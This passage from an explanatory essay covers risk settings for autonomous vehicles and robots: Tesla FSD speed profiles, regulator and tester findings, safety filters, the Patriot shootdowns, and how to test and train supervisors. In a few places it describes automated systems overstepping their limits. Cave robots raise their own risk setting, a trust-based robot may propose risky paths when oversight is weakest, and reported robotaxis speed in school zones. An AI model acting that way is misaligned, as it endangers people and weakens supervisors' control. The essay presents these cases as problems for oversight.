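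Designers set the levels of autonomy the vehicle may use in each situation, and it needs a person's permission to try any other. Basich and colleagues suggest starting with tighter limits where failure would have serious consequences. They tested the method in simulation and integrated it with a prototype car.

Its weakness is that the vehicle estimates its competence from what the supervisor does. It will learn to ask for help too often if a nervous novice overrides good decisions, and too rarely if a distracted supervisor never overrides anything, which is the more dangerous error. The vehicle should also learn from falls, near misses and the result of each override.

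A robot can also ask for help in order to take more risk. Wang, Humphrey and colleagues (2017), in *Trust-based Multi-Robot Symbolic Motion Planning with a Human-in-the-Loop*, simulated robots that normally keep well clear of obstacles. When a robot estimates that the supervisor's trust is high enough, it can suggest a shorter but riskier path between the obstacles. A supervisor who agrees then places the waypoints. In Team MARBLE's narrow cave, such a robot might have pointed out the opening instead of leaving the supervisor to find it. The timing is questionable, though, because Muir and Moray's operators monitored automation less when they trusted it more. A robot that waits for high trust may therefore propose its riskiest paths when the supervisor is watching least closely.

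A vehicle that lowers its autonomy and stops for approval also needs a safe way to wait if the supervisor is slow to answer. Preferably, it should wait within radio range and keep enough battery to get home.

A vehicle won't send a request for help with a problem it hasn't detected. The robot that chose the wrong tunnel in Jiang and colleagues' experiment was not stuck, so nothing triggered a request, and the robot with the unmapped hole in its path would keep walking without sending a message. CoSTAR's software retries a failed task several times before reporting the failure to the supervisor, but this works only for faults the software can recognise. The supervisor still has to compare the camera view with the map to find other problems.

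## Deciding who may choose more risk, and how much

An organisation has to know who could be hurt before it can decide how much risk a supervisor may choose. If nobody else is underground, the supervisor in the mine is risking only a robot, and its owner can decide beforehand how many robots a search is worth. But if a rescue crew is working below the rubble, the same risk setting could send stones down onto people who had no say in it.

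On a public road, the person who gains from more risk is often not the person in danger. A driver who covers 10 km at 60 km/h instead of 50 arrives two minutes earlier, but the car has 44 per cent more kinetic energy if it hits a pedestrian, who gains nothing from the faster trip. Cars also provide the best-documented example of a risk setting that members of the public control, because Tesla sells one that drivers can change with a thumb.

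### What Tesla's profiles change

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, steers, brakes and changes lanes while the driver watches and stays ready to take over. The US manual page, *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)*, lists five speed profiles.

| Profile | What the car does |
|---|---|
| Sloth (the default) | Stays under the speed limit |
| Chill | Keeps to slower lanes and rarely changes lane |
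| Standard | Drives at normal speed and matches the traffic |
| Hurry | Drives faster and changes lane more often |
| Mad Max | Drives faster than in Hurry and changes lane more often |

The driver can switch profiles while the car is moving, on the touchscreen or by rolling a button on the steering wheel. The car keeps the last choice for the next drive, so someone who selected Mad Max when running late on Monday will start with it on Tuesday, though the touchscreen shows the profile whenever the system is engaged.

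The manual gives no speeds for any profile. The car also uses posted limits, navigation data, the speed of other vehicles and past data from other Teslas. According to the release notes that introduced Mad Max, reproduced in Tessie's *Version 2025.32.8.20*, a more assertive profile has a higher maximum speed. The release also changed the button, which used to set an exact offset in miles or kilometres per hour and now selects a profile. Drivers therefore no longer set a number they can check against the speedometer, although under the same notes they are responsible for the car's speed at all times.

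Software updates can also change what a setting's name means. A later edition of Tesla's *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)*, for Mexico, describes the Sloth setting as driving "at or below" the speed limit. That may only be more careful wording, but a driver can't easily tell whether the car's behavior has changed.

The settings a driver may choose depend on the country. The Dutch-market edition of Tesla's *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)* has no named profiles. Drivers set a maximum speed as a percentage above the detected speed limit, and can let the car adjust that maximum based on its camera data. They must also watch a video and pass a quiz before using the system, whereas US drivers get a pop-up window to read. The Driven, an Australian electric-car site, tried the version released there in June 2026 and found a menu that ran from Sloth to Hurry, without Mad Max.

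### Why developers want more assertive cars

Tesla has offered driving profiles since an early test version of the software, when they were called Chill, Average and Assertive. Average and Assertive allowed rolling stops, in which the car illegally passes a stop sign slowly without halting. According to InsideEVs' *Tesla FSD Now Has Selectable Modes*, Tesla wanted to let users control such behaviours, though the profiles were hard to tell apart in normal driving. In early 2022, after discussions with the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), Tesla recalled about 54,000 cars to remove rolling stops from all the profiles, but drivers could still choose between them.

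The appeal of Tesla's Mad Max driver assistance mode seems to be mostly speed. When reporters asked about it in October 2025, Tesla reposted a comment praising how fast it moves through traffic, according to Claims Journal's *Agency Questions Tesla About ‘Mad Max’ Driver Assistance Mode* (2025).

Developers also argue, more convincingly, that a timid car causes trouble for everyone else. It brakes unexpectedly, or waits at a junction until the drivers behind do something foolish. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, gave a similar reason in 2025 for making its cars more assertive. This argument justifies keeping up with traffic, which the Standard profile does, but not a profile that goes faster than Hurry.

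### Whether people want a car that drives as they do

In *Do You Want Your Autonomous Car to Drive Like You?* (2017), Basu and colleagues tested whether people prefer a car that shares their driving style. Participants drove in a simulator, then rode in a simulated autonomous car that used their own recorded style, a more aggressive one, or a more defensive one. They tended to prefer a car significantly more defensive than they were. They also tended to choose the style they believed was their own, but they drove more aggressively than they thought. Their preferences also varied with the traffic situation.

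The automated driving style people prefer seems to depend on their age. Hartwich and colleagues found in 2018 that younger drivers liked a style that resembled their own, while older drivers preferred one that didn't. So copying the owner's driving is a poor default, and a single profile for every road probably wouldn't suit even one person well.

In these studies, researchers asked people inside the car, but not cyclists, about comfort and enjoyment, using simulators where nobody could get hurt. The results suggest that many drivers won't choose an assertive profile, but they offer little evidence about the drivers who seek it out.

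### What regulators and testers have said

NHTSA contacted Tesla about its Mad Max driver assistance mode in October 2025, after drivers reported on social media that it could exceed posted speed limits. The agency also said that the person behind the wheel is "fully responsible" for driving and obeying traffic law, according to Reuters' *US agency asks Tesla about 'Mad Max' driver assistance mode* (2025).

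NHTSA (2025) had already opened a much larger investigation on 7 October into traffic violations by cars using FSD, covering about 2.9 million vehicles. It began with 58 reports, including 14 crashes and 23 injuries. In December NHTSA (2025) asked Tesla for information on how well the system detects and responds to signals, signs and lane markings. By then the count had grown to 62 complaints, 14 reports from Tesla and four from the media, according to Asianet Newsable's *Tesla faces tough questions from US regulator as FSD probe widens*. These totals aren't broken down by profile, so they can't show whether Mad Max is more dangerous than Chill.

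In March 2026, NHTSA also upgraded its separate investigation of crashes in poor visibility to an engineering analysis, a stage often required before a recall, according to Teslarati's *Tesla Full Self-Driving gets latest bit of scrutiny from NHTSA* (2026). The investigation covers 3.2 million vehicles and followed nine crashes, one of them fatal, according to Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026).

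The agency's answer about responsibility doesn't work for a car with no driver. Tesla began commercial service in Austin in September 2026 with the Cybercab, which lacks a conventional steering wheel and pedals, and NHTSA (2026) opened an audit of how the company had certified it. Later that month, someone petitioned the agency to investigate Tesla's robotaxis for exceeding the speed limit in active school zones. The file that NHTSA (2026) opened on 9 October covers about 1,000 vehicles and lists four incidents, three of them taken from social media, with no crashes or injuries. La Opinión's *Tesla enfrenta nuevas dudas por sus robotaxis en zonas escolares* (2026) explains that the agency has until 21 January 2027 to accept or reject the petition, and that opening the file doesn't imply that Tesla broke any rule. But if the claim is true, the company will have chosen that speed, since no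 occupant of a Cybercab can press a brake pedal.

The Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, approved FSD in April 2026 after more than a year and a half of testing. RDW reports in its *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised* that the testing included over 1,000 test runs of its own. It classes FSD as driver assistance, so the driver stays responsible. In July, the Belgian road-safety group Johanna.be tested the system over about 400 km. The group's findings came out in September and got wider coverage in November.

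A Belgian safety group found that a Tesla using the company's supervised self-driving system exceeded the limit in 55 per cent of the 30 km/h zones tested, where it averaged 44 km/h, according to *Study Finds that FSD Drives like a Homicidal Maniac Around Cyclists* (Landymore, 2026). A car has more than twice as much kinetic energy at 44 km/h as at 30. In 90 per cent of the zones, the screen showed the driver the wrong limit, often 50, even though the car had recognised the 30 sign at the roadside. The screen did not show the right limit on any of six cycle streets, where Belgian law forbids cars to overtake cyclists, and the driver had to abort several attempts to overtake. However, *Tesla’s supervised self-driving system often misreads speed limits, Belgian safety group finds* (Reuters, 2026) reports that the group also found the car cautious and courteous around pedestrians and cyclists.

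Johanna.be is an advocacy group, and its test lasted only three days. Tesla's own study, published in September, concluded that cars using FSD don't speed excessively and keep pace with surrounding traffic. Both findings could be right, because traffic in a 30 zone often goes faster than 30.

The fault in the Belgian result lies mainly in the car's model of its surroundings, which no risk setting corrects, so the result is not evidence about Mad Max. It does show why a speed offset is a weak limit. Tesla has promised European regulators that its cars will go no more than 10 per cent over the speed limit, according to Dagens PS's *Teslas robottaxi under lupp*. A car that mistakes a 30 zone for a 50 zone could drive at 55 and still be within 10 per cent of the speed limit it registered. Woodard's (2026) *Tesla 'Full Self-Driving' One Step Closer To Recreating Human Driving* reports that the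 European Transport Safety Council objects to the offset feature altogether.

Flemish officials responded to the study much as NHTSA did to Mad Max, by saying that the driver is 100 per cent responsible. That settles who is responsible for a crash, but it doesn't give drivers the information they need to prevent one if the screen shows the wrong limit and the profile has no stated speed. Better software may even make crashes harder to prevent. AMCI Testing (2026) drove more than 1,000 miles with a recent version, found it much improved, and warned that the improvement will tend to lull drivers into supervising less closely.

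### Limits that hold at every setting

Designers can let supervisors choose freely within limits they can't remove, rather than trusting each one to choose well. Run-time assurance enforces such limits. Hobbs and colleagues describe the safety layer as a filter that changes each command as little as safety allows, whether the command comes from a person or software.

The filter's check does not depend on how the planner chose a command, so engineers can replace the planner without repeating the proof that the filter works. The same reasoning should apply when a supervisor moves a risk slider, because bold and cautious commands go through the same check.

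It isn't enough for the filter to check that the vehicle is within its limits right now. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 mph. It hasn't hit anything, but it is going to. The filter has to keep the vehicle in states from which it can still save itself. For a vehicle approaching a drop, this means:

distance to the drop > v² / 2a

Here v is the speed and a is how hard the vehicle can brake. If the mine robot brakes at 0.5 m/s², it needs 25 cm to stop from 0.5 m/s and 1 m to stop from 1 m/s. If a supervisor doubles the robot's speed, the filter automatically steps in four times as far from the edge.

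The guarantee depends on the accuracy of the filter's model. If wet rock halves the braking force, the stopping distance doubles, and a filter that assumes dry rock will act too late. The filter also can't protect the robot from a shaft the sensors haven't detected, or hold a car to a 30 km/h limit if its software has the limit as 50.

Anderson's (2013) doctoral thesis at MIT, *Constraint-Based Navigation for Safe, Shared Control of Ground Vehicles*, provides some evidence on whether people drive worse when they know a system will step in to keep them safe. He built a remote-driving system that finds a corridor of safe ground between obstacles and lets the driver go anywhere inside it, rather than following a planned path. The system continually predicts how hard the vehicle would have to manoeuvre to stay in the corridor, and takes a larger share of the steering as the predicted manoeuvre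 gets harder.

Twenty drivers steered an uncrewed vehicle through an outdoor obstacle course in 1,200 trials. With the system's help, they drove 26 per cent faster, had 78 per cent fewer collisions and reacted 8.7 per cent faster to a second task. The drivers used some of the protection to go faster but were still much safer than without it.

On average the system took just under 43 per cent of the available control, yet drivers' confidence rose by 44 per cent and their sense of control by 12 per cent. People may feel in control when the vehicle goes where they meant it to go, regardless of who steers.

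The study is good evidence that people can drive fast within firm limits. But the drivers were steering rather than supervising a planner, and none had a risk setting to change, so the study doesn't show what people would do if they could switch the limits off.

### When a mission needs the limits lifted

Some missions do need such a switch. Suppose the mine robot must turn back when its battery reaches 40 per cent, and at 41 per cent its microphone picks up someone calling from the next chamber. A sensible supervisor would send it on and accept losing it. Hobbs and colleagues accept that run-time assurance is not always appropriate, and fighter pilots can switch Auto GCAS off. Operators may also switch off a limit that interferes too often, as pilots did with earlier ground-warning systems.

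Who may waive a limit depends on who would bear the loss it prevents. The battery limit protects the robot, so the robot's owner can waive it. But a limit that keeps the robot from dislodging stones above a rescue crew protects the crew, and neither the owner nor the supervisor can waive it on the crew's behalf.

People under pressure also overestimate how often they need an exception. Suppose one mission in 500 truly requires lifting a limit, but supervisors believe one in 20 does. If they can easily lift the limit themselves, they will do so 25 times in 500 missions and be wrong 24 times. If a second person has to agree, and turns down nine in ten of the mistaken requests, two or three mistakes remain. Requiring a second person's agreement also causes delays and, occasionally, a refusal that someone regrets.

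The numbers are invented, but I think the arrangement they support is reasonable for most vehicles. The supervisor may lift one named limit, for one place and a short time, with a second person's agreement if there is time to get it. For cases where there isn't time, the organisation can decide before the mission which limits the supervisor may lift alone.

Cars need less of this than one might think. A driver can still press the accelerator, as the driver in the 2026 Texas crash did, so a driving profile doesn't have to include illegal speeds to allow for emergencies such as taking someone to hospital.

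### Weapons: a posture set from above

Armed forces don't leave this choice to the crew. Rules of engagement state when, and against whom, a unit may use force. Air-defence units also work under a weapon control status, which a higher commander sets and can change during an operation.

| Status | The crew may fire at |
|---|---|
| Weapons hold | Nothing, except in self-defence or on a direct order |
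| Weapons tight | Only targets identified as hostile |
| Weapons free | Any target not identified as friendly |

This is a risk setting with three positions. Moving towards "free" makes it less likely that an enemy gets through and more likely that the crew shoots down a friendly aircraft. All three positions allow self-defence, an exception that mattered in Iraq in 2003.

The Patriot is a US missile system that can identify aircraft and missiles and fire at them automatically. On 23 March 2003, a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado that was returning to base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. The British board of inquiry found that the system had classified the aircraft as a missile that homes in on radars. The Tornado didn't answer the battery's electronic identification signal, and the battery's crew fired in self-defence. The classification rules were very broad, covering such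 missiles from all over the world and not just the ones Iraq might have. Although they looked like a technical detail, those rules were part of the risk posture too, and a stricter control status would not have corrected them.

On 2 April, another Patriot unit shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot. According to Paul Scharre's *Army of None* (2018), crews had been keeping their launchers on standby since the Tornado was lost. When a false missile track appeared, an officer ordered the launchers to "ready" as a precaution. The system was in its automatic firing mode, so it fired as soon as the launchers were ready, although nobody had given an order to shoot. Neither setting alone would have caused the launch, but the officer changed one without taking account of the other.

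The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reviewed the Patriot's performance in 2005. The system operated largely automatically and its crews had learned to trust the software, which suits a heavy missile attack. In Iraq, however, Patriot units engaged nine ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. Even if the system mistook only one flight in 10,000 for a missile, it would produce about four false alarms alongside the nine real missiles. The Board recommended more oversight and control by operators. The same reliance on automation can be sensible in one war and reckless in another, and the crew at the screen is badly placed to see the difference.

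The January 2023 version of US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 sets requirements for the interfaces of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. The interface must be easy for trained operators to understand, give them feedback on the system's status, and provide clear procedures for activating and deactivating the system's functions. The weapon's design must also let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The weapon must keep each engagement within the time and area they intended or, if it cannot, stop or request further input.

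The terms "readily understandable" and "appropriate" give whoever tests the weapon a lot of discretion. A strict tester would ask whether the officer in April 2003 could have seen, before giving the order, that "ready" would make the weapon fire.

### Who may set what, and what to log

The same division of authority could work for a car, a mine robot or an air-defence battery.

| Who | What they may set |
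|---|---|
| Regulator, or another authority acting for the public | Limits that protect people outside the vehicle |
| Owner or commander | The range of risk settings, the default, and which limits someone may lift and with whose agreement |
| Supervisor or driver | Any setting within that range |
| Passengers and others who share the danger | A more cautious setting, or a stop |
| The vehicle's software | A more cautious setting; it may propose a bolder one but not adopt it |

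Nobody should need permission to ask for more caution, although the software may have to delay the change until the vehicle is off the slope or out of the fast lane. The cave robots accept more risk to free themselves, which breaks the last rule. An owner could allow this as a stated exception, provided the screen shows it.

The scheme depends on records, and public records about cars are poor. After a Tesla struck a parked police car in California in October 2026, the driver reportedly told investigators that he had been asleep with FSD engaged. Digital Trends points out that only the car's data can confirm this. *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) describes how redactions in the federal files limit what the public can learn about such cases. In the low-visibility investigation, nearly all of the 55 documents on NHTSA's page were fully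 redacted or contained Tesla's requests for redaction, according to Land Line's *Tesla ‘self-driving’ feature under scrutiny as feds ramp up investigation*.

A useful log would record, with times:

- the risk setting, every change to it, and whether a person or the software made the change
- the limits in force, any that someone lifted, who agreed and why
- what the vehicle believed at that moment, such as the speed limit it had detected
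- each command the safety layer altered, and each human override
- the software version, since an update can change what a setting does

Investigators would also need the same data from uneventful journeys. Having a third of the crashes happen in Mad Max would be alarming if drivers used that setting for a twentieth of their miles, but unremarkable if they used it for a third.

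## Testing and training supervisors

An organisation that lets supervisors choose how much risk a vehicle takes needs to know whether they choose well. The supervisor in the mine should accept the planner's sound plans and reject its bad ones at every setting they may use.

To judge a supervisor's trust score, a tester needs independent evidence of how well the system performs, as *Cognitive transparency and trust calibration in explainable AI systems* points out. A score of 6 out of 7 would suit a planner that is nearly always right, but it would be too high for one that fails a third of the time. The usual test is to make the system more or less trustworthy and measure how much people rely on it, according to *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026). In a simulated mine, a tester could give the planner a worse map halfway through. If the supervisor kept accepting routes at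 the same rate, their trust would not depend on how good the routes were.

### Ways to measure trust and reliance

| Measure | What it can show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Questionnaire after a mission | What the supervisor believes about the planner | It misses changes during the mission |
| Continuous rating | When trust rises or falls | Asking for ratings can change behaviour |
| Accepting, rejecting and overriding plans | Reliance | It means little unless the tester knows which plans were sound |
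| Monitoring, such as where the supervisor looks | How closely they check | Workload and stakes affect it as well as trust |

Some questionnaires are more useful than a single trust score. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (2026) describes the Trust of Automated Systems Test, which measures how well people think they understand a system separately from how well they think it performs. A supervisor who rates the planner highly for performance but reports not understanding it may struggle when conditions change.

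Repeatedly asking supervisors about their trust in automation can change how much they rely on it. In Torner's *The Effect of Intermediate Trust Ratings on Automation Reliance* (2023), 118 people identified drones in images with the help of an automated aid. Rating their trust during the task made them rely on the aid more. A tester who wants to know how supervisors normally behave should therefore run some sessions without ratings.

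Records of behaviour can also mislead. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments on how people use AI advice. Eight measured how often people agreed with the advice, and eight measured how often people changed their minds after seeing it, but neither measure shows whether the advice was right.

Most of the experiments also asked people for their own decision before showing them the advice. This helps because accepting a route the supervisor would have chosen anyway doesn't show whether they rely on the planner. The most informative cases are those where the supervisor and the planner disagree and only one is right. A supervisor who relies on the planner appropriately will switch to its route when their own first choice was wrong, and keep their own when the planner is wrong.

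*Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* describes complacency as checking an automated system less often than one should and performing worse as a result. To score a supervisor's monitoring, the tester therefore has to work out how often the supervisor should check. For the robot in the mine, that might mean looking at the camera once before each new passage, and more closely before any rubble.

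### The trial in an F-16 simulator

Continuous trust ratings could show, during a mission, that a supervisor's trust no longer fits the planner. In *Effects of Trust Calibration on Human-Machine Team Performance in Operational Environments*, Hartzler, Scielzo and colleagues (2023) tested this kind of rating with 28 people who directed four or eight simulated drones to find tornado survivors and bring them supplies. Participants could update their trust rating, from 1 to 5, at any time, and the screen prompted them if they didn't. The software suggested flight paths, some of which went through smoke or out of the search area.

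Participants were more likely to accept suggestions without reading them when their trust rating was high, so the rating did reflect behaviour. But they read 81 per cent of the 841 sets of suggestions before deciding, and accepted only 23 sets unread. Hartzler and colleagues think the workload was too low; almost any supervisor will look careful when the test is easy. The trust ratings had no meaningful correlation with success in the mission.

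Scielzo and Lin (2025), in *Effects of Human-Machine Interface Recommendation Accuracy on Trust*, then tried the measure in an F-16 simulator. Fourteen military pilots and 14 people with little or no flying experience each flew four missions while directing four uncrewed aircraft from a tablet. Each mission had five possible air-defence targets, some of them decoys. The tablet showed a confidence score that each target was real, based on the uncrewed aircraft's combined sensor readings, and a score above 80 per cent counted as a recommendation to attack. Participants could also check the readings from individual aircraft. After each decision, they received a report on whether they had been right.

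The scores were accurate throughout one mission and inaccurate throughout another. In a third mission they started accurate and became inaccurate, and in the fourth they did the reverse. Trust averaged 3.82 out of 5 across the two missions that started with accurate scores, and 2.37 across the other two. The trust measure responds to the quality of the advice, at least when people quickly find out whether it was right. The supervisor in the mine often won't find out, because nobody learns whether a rejected route would have been safe.

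The evidence that the measure predicts good decisions is much weaker. Participants' continuous ratings were not significantly related to how accurately they identified targets or how often they followed recommendations. Their answers to a questionnaire after each mission were related to both (correlations of 0.41 and 0.48), but by then they knew how they had done. Scielzo and Lin claim in their discussion that both measures are linked to performance, but their results support this only for the questionnaire.

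They also conclude that first impressions anchored trust, because later changes in accuracy made no significant difference. But they compared averages for whole missions, which can't show whether trust changed after accuracy did. Also, three of the five scores were accurate in the mission that started well, against two in the one that started badly. The paper's text and its table of missions give different orders for the accurate and inaccurate scores.

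First impressions may still matter. In the tornado experiment, participants whose first suggestions were poor later rejected more of the good ones. *Dynamic Human Trust Modeling of Autonomous Agents With Varying Capability and Strategy* (2024) also found that the order of an agent's good and bad performance influences trust. A fair test should therefore show some supervisors the planner's failures early and others the same failures late.

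### One hundred plans

Suppose two supervisors each review the same 100 plans, 85 sound and 15 bad. The first accepts every plan, while the second rejects 12 of the bad plans but also 20 of the sound ones. A supervisor loses 10 points for accepting a bad plan, perhaps because the robot needs rescuing, and 1 point for rejecting a sound one, because of the delay.

| | Accepts everything | Selective |
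|---|---|---|
| Sound plans accepted | 85 | 65 |
| Sound plans rejected | 0 | 20 |
| Bad plans accepted | 15 | 3 |
| Bad plans rejected | 0 | 12 |
| Correct decisions | 85 | 77 |
| Total loss | 15 × 10 = 150 | 3 × 10 + 20 × 1 = 50 |

The supervisor who accepts every plan makes more correct decisions than the selective supervisor but loses three times as much. The selective supervisor loses less whenever accepting a bad plan causes more than about 1.7 times the loss of rejecting a sound one. Accuracy was nevertheless one of the most common measures in the experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, appearing in 16 of the 22.

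The same costs give a rule for a single plan. If the chance that the plan is bad is p, accepting it loses 10p on average and rejecting it loses 1 − p. The supervisor should reject when

10p > 1 − p, which means p > 1/11, or about 9 per cent.

The supervisor should sometimes reject a plan that is 90 per cent likely to be sound. If accepting a bad plan lost 100 points, the threshold for rejection would fall to a 1 in 101 chance that the plan is bad. *Human versus automation in responding to failures* uses a similar calculation to decide whether a person or a machine should detect failures, based on how often each misses a failure or raises a false alarm, the penalty for each error and how common failures are.

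In this example 15 per cent of plans are bad, which is above the threshold, so a supervisor who couldn't tell good plans from bad would do best to reject them all, losing only 85 points. An organisation in that position should ask whether the planner is ready to use. The selective supervisor loses 50 points, less than under either fixed policy, so their judgement adds something.

A trainer can also use the selective supervisor's loss of 50 points to work out what that supervisor needs to learn. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) separates the loss from relying on advice too much or too little overall from the loss from relying on it in the wrong cases. A simplified version of this method compares the supervisor with someone who also rejects 32 plans but can tell perfectly which are bad. That person would reject all 15 bad plans and 17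 sound ones, losing 17 points. So 17 of the supervisor's 50 points come from rejecting too many plans, and the other 33 from rejecting the wrong ones. Telling the supervisor how reliable the planner is could help with the first problem, while the second calls for more practice or a display that gives better clues about individual plans.

### A separate test for each setting

If the planner succeeds 98 per cent of the time at a cautious setting and 90 per cent at an aggressive one, and the supervisor uses the two equally often, the average success rate is 94 per cent. By the rule above, a supervisor who knows nothing else about a plan should accept it at the cautious setting, where 2 per cent of plans are bad, and reject it at the aggressive one, where 10 per cent are. A supervisor who remembers only the average would expect 6 per cent to be bad and accept plans at both settings.

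Combining test results across settings can hide this mistake. A supervisor who accepts 94 per cent of plans at each setting appears to match the planner's overall success rate, while relying on the planner too little at the cautious setting and too much at the aggressive one. Even matching the success rate at each setting is weak evidence of good judgement, because the supervisor might be accepting the wrong plans.

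In *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias*, participants looked for underwater mines in sonar images with help from software that raised many false alarms in one block of trials and few in another. Half of each group had the blocks in one order and half in the other. A test of the mine robot's supervisors could use the same design, with one block at the cautious setting and one at the bold setting, and score each block separately. It should also include some changes of setting within a mission, because that is when supervisors are most likely to apply what they learned at the old setting.

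### Why a clean record can't confirm a small risk

A supervisor's experience is not enough to estimate those success rates if failures are rare. Thirty clean runs, like the twenty clean rubble crossings, are weak evidence, because a robot that fails in 10 per cent of runs will still complete thirty in a row without failing about 4 per cent of the time (0.9³⁰ ≈ 0.042).

After n runs without a failure, the upper 95 per cent confidence limit on the failure rate is about 3/n, or 10 per cent after 30 runs. To support a claim that the rate is below 0.1 per cent, a team needs about 3,000 runs without a failure, or about 4,700 runs if one fails. At half an hour each, 3,000 runs take 1,500 hours, and the team needs that many hours at each setting for which it makes the claim. The runs also have to cover the conditions of the real mission.

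Simulation can supply thousands of runs, but it shares any error in the planner's model of the world. For very small risks, an approver has to rely on simulation, analysis and hard limits, and an experienced supervisor's confidence adds almost no further evidence.

Tests of supervisors also need many bad plans. If 2 per cent of a planner's plans are bad, a supervisor who reviews 100 of them will see about two, so the tester has to plant more. The selective supervisor caught 12 out of 15 bad plans, which is consistent with a true detection rate of anywhere from about 52 to 96 per cent. Catching 80 out of 100 would narrow the range to between 71 and 87 per cent.

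But planting many bad plans makes the test easier. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* cites research in which people detected more of an automated system's failures when the system was less reliable. A supervisor who does well when one plan in seven is bad may do worse when only one in fifty is. Testers could use a short session with many bad plans to check whether the supervisor can recognise them, and longer sessions with very few to check whether the supervisor stays attentive.

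### Training

Training should show supervisors both how the planner succeeds and how it fails. In the mine-detection experiment, the experimenter told participants that the software was imperfect and showed them an example of each possible result: a mine it found, a mine it missed, a false alarm, and an image with no mine that it correctly left unmarked. For the robot in the mine, the equivalent examples would be a sound route, a route into an unmapped hole, a needless detour, and a refusal that saved the robot.

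Trainers should mix the failures with successes. Raees and Papangelis list a poor first impression of a system among the influences that made people's reliance less appropriate. In the tornado experiment, participants who started with poor suggestions were too ready to reject good ones. A course that opens with a long run of crashes might produce supervisors who override the vehicle even when its decisions are good.

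Supervisors also need practice at each setting. *Multi-device trust transfer* explains that repeating one task brings people's trust closer to how well the system does that task. Practice at the cautious setting should therefore make supervisors' trust more accurate mainly at that setting. In a simulator, they can send the robot across rubble at the bold setting until they have seen it fall several times, without the expense of real falls underground.

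A good exercise is to have supervisors predict the planner's choice before they see it. At the fork in the mine, the trainee writes down which route they would take, which route the robot will take, and the slider setting at which the robot's route would change. A trainee who prefers the flat passage but correctly predicts that the robot will take the rubble understands the planner without agreeing with its choice. Some exercises should include a hazard that is visible on camera but missing from the map, where the correct prediction is that the robot will walk into it.

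The evidence for this exercise is indirect. Raees and Papangelis report positive results for "cognitive forcing", which makes people think for themselves instead of simply accepting advice. However, 20 of the 22 studies in their review used novices, and the interventions had mixed results overall. Showing people the AI's uncertainty had no clear effect in the study they list, although it helped pilots dealing with icing in McGuirl and Sarter's experiment. An organisation should test its own training by comparing supervisors' errors before the course, after it, and again some weeks later.

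A software update can make a supervisor's earlier training wrong. Hobbs and colleagues note that engineers need to qualify a spacecraft design only once, as long as the design doesn't change. A supervisor's qualification should likewise remain valid only as long as the software doesn't change. After an update, the developer can run the old and new software on a fixed set of saved situations, at every risk setting, and list the cases where the planner's choices differ. Supervisors can then practise those cases in a short refresher. If the list is long, they should retake the full test.

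### Cues that warn of overreliance

Training may not be enough when conditions change during a mission. Okamura and Yamada (2020), in *Adaptive trust calibration for human-AI collaboration*, tested software that warns people when they seem to rely too much on automation. Participants flew a simulated drone along a road and, at each checkpoint, could let the drone inspect the road for potholes or inspect an image themselves. In good weather, the drone was right 90 per cent of the time. In a thunderstorm, it was right only 50 per cent of the time, while participants who inspected the image themselves were right almost 90 per cent of the time. An indicator always showed the drone's current reliability.

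The software gave a cue when a participant chose automatic inspection in conditions where people did better, if they had also done so at at least one of the previous two checkpoints. Four groups each received a different cue, and a fifth received none.

| Cue | Inspected by hand, good weather | Inspected by hand, storm | Correct results, storm |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15% | 22% | 60% |
| Red warning triangle | 11% | 37% | 62% |
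| Falling tone | 20% | 42% | 65% |
| Cartoon drone with eyes | 20% | 37% | 62% |
| "This choice might not be a good idea" | 17% | 63% | 72% |

Without a cue, participants didn't significantly change their behaviour in the storm, even though the indicator showed that the drone had become unreliable. Every group with a cue inspected significantly more by hand. The written message worked best, probably because it referred to the choice the participant had just made. The group that received it was also significantly better than the group without cues at telling potholes from sound road. The groups didn't differ significantly in their overall share of correct results.

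This is good evidence that a well-timed message can change what people do when a constant display doesn't. It doesn't show that participants learned to judge the drone, because the cues continued throughout the storm and nobody tested them without the cues afterwards. The analysis also leaves out 78 of the 194 participants, because they strayed from the route and ran out of time.

The software has to determine when the person would do better, which is the main difficulty outside the laboratory. Okamura and Yamada could determine this because they controlled the drone's reliability and designed the images. A robot doesn't detect when it has missed a hazard. Their rule also compares only success rates, although they suggest adding a weight for other reasons to prefer one choice. A vehicle with a risk setting would need a rule that accounts for the current setting and how serious each error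 would be.

Later systems choose when to give cues in other ways. *Self-assessment in machines boosts human Trust* describes Pred-RC, a method that predicts how a cue would affect the person's reliance before deciding whether to show it. *CRiDiT* (2026) describes a testbed that subtracts an estimate of the system's trustworthiness from an estimate of the user's trust. If the user's trust is 0.8, the system's trustworthiness is 0.6 and the threshold is 0.15, the difference of 0.2 triggers a warning of overtrust. A difference of −0.2 would trigger a warning of undertrust.

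The subtraction makes sense only if both numbers use the same scale. A supervisor who rates their trust at 4 out of 5 doesn't necessarily expect 80 per cent of plans to succeed. It would be safer to ask how many of the next ten plans they expect to be sound at the current setting, and compare the answer with the planner's record at that setting.

### A checklist for approving a system

The person who approves a vehicle with a risk setting should see evidence for each of these points, from records or a demonstration:

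1. The documentation states which quantity the setting changes, which end is cautious, and which limits hold at every setting, with any exceptions.
2. For each setting, the developer reports the number of runs, the failures, the conditions and the software version, along with the highest failure rate that the results can't rule out.
3. The owner has put a cost on accepting a bad plan and on rejecting a sound one, and has worked out the break-even point before seeing the supervisors' results.
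4. The people who took the test resemble those who will do the job, and had a realistic workload.
5. The test results give bad plans accepted and sound plans rejected separately for each setting. The supervisors' total loss is lower than if they had accepted every plan or rejected every plan.
6. Some of the bad plans in the test looked good to the planner, for example because the map lacked a hazard. Some sessions contained very few bad plans.
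7. After an interruption, supervisors can say which setting is active and why, and they restore the default when the reason has passed.
8. Supervisors have shown that they can choose correctly between changing the setting, overriding one decision, taking control and stopping.
9. The software enforces the limits on who may choose more risk, and the log records every change of setting.
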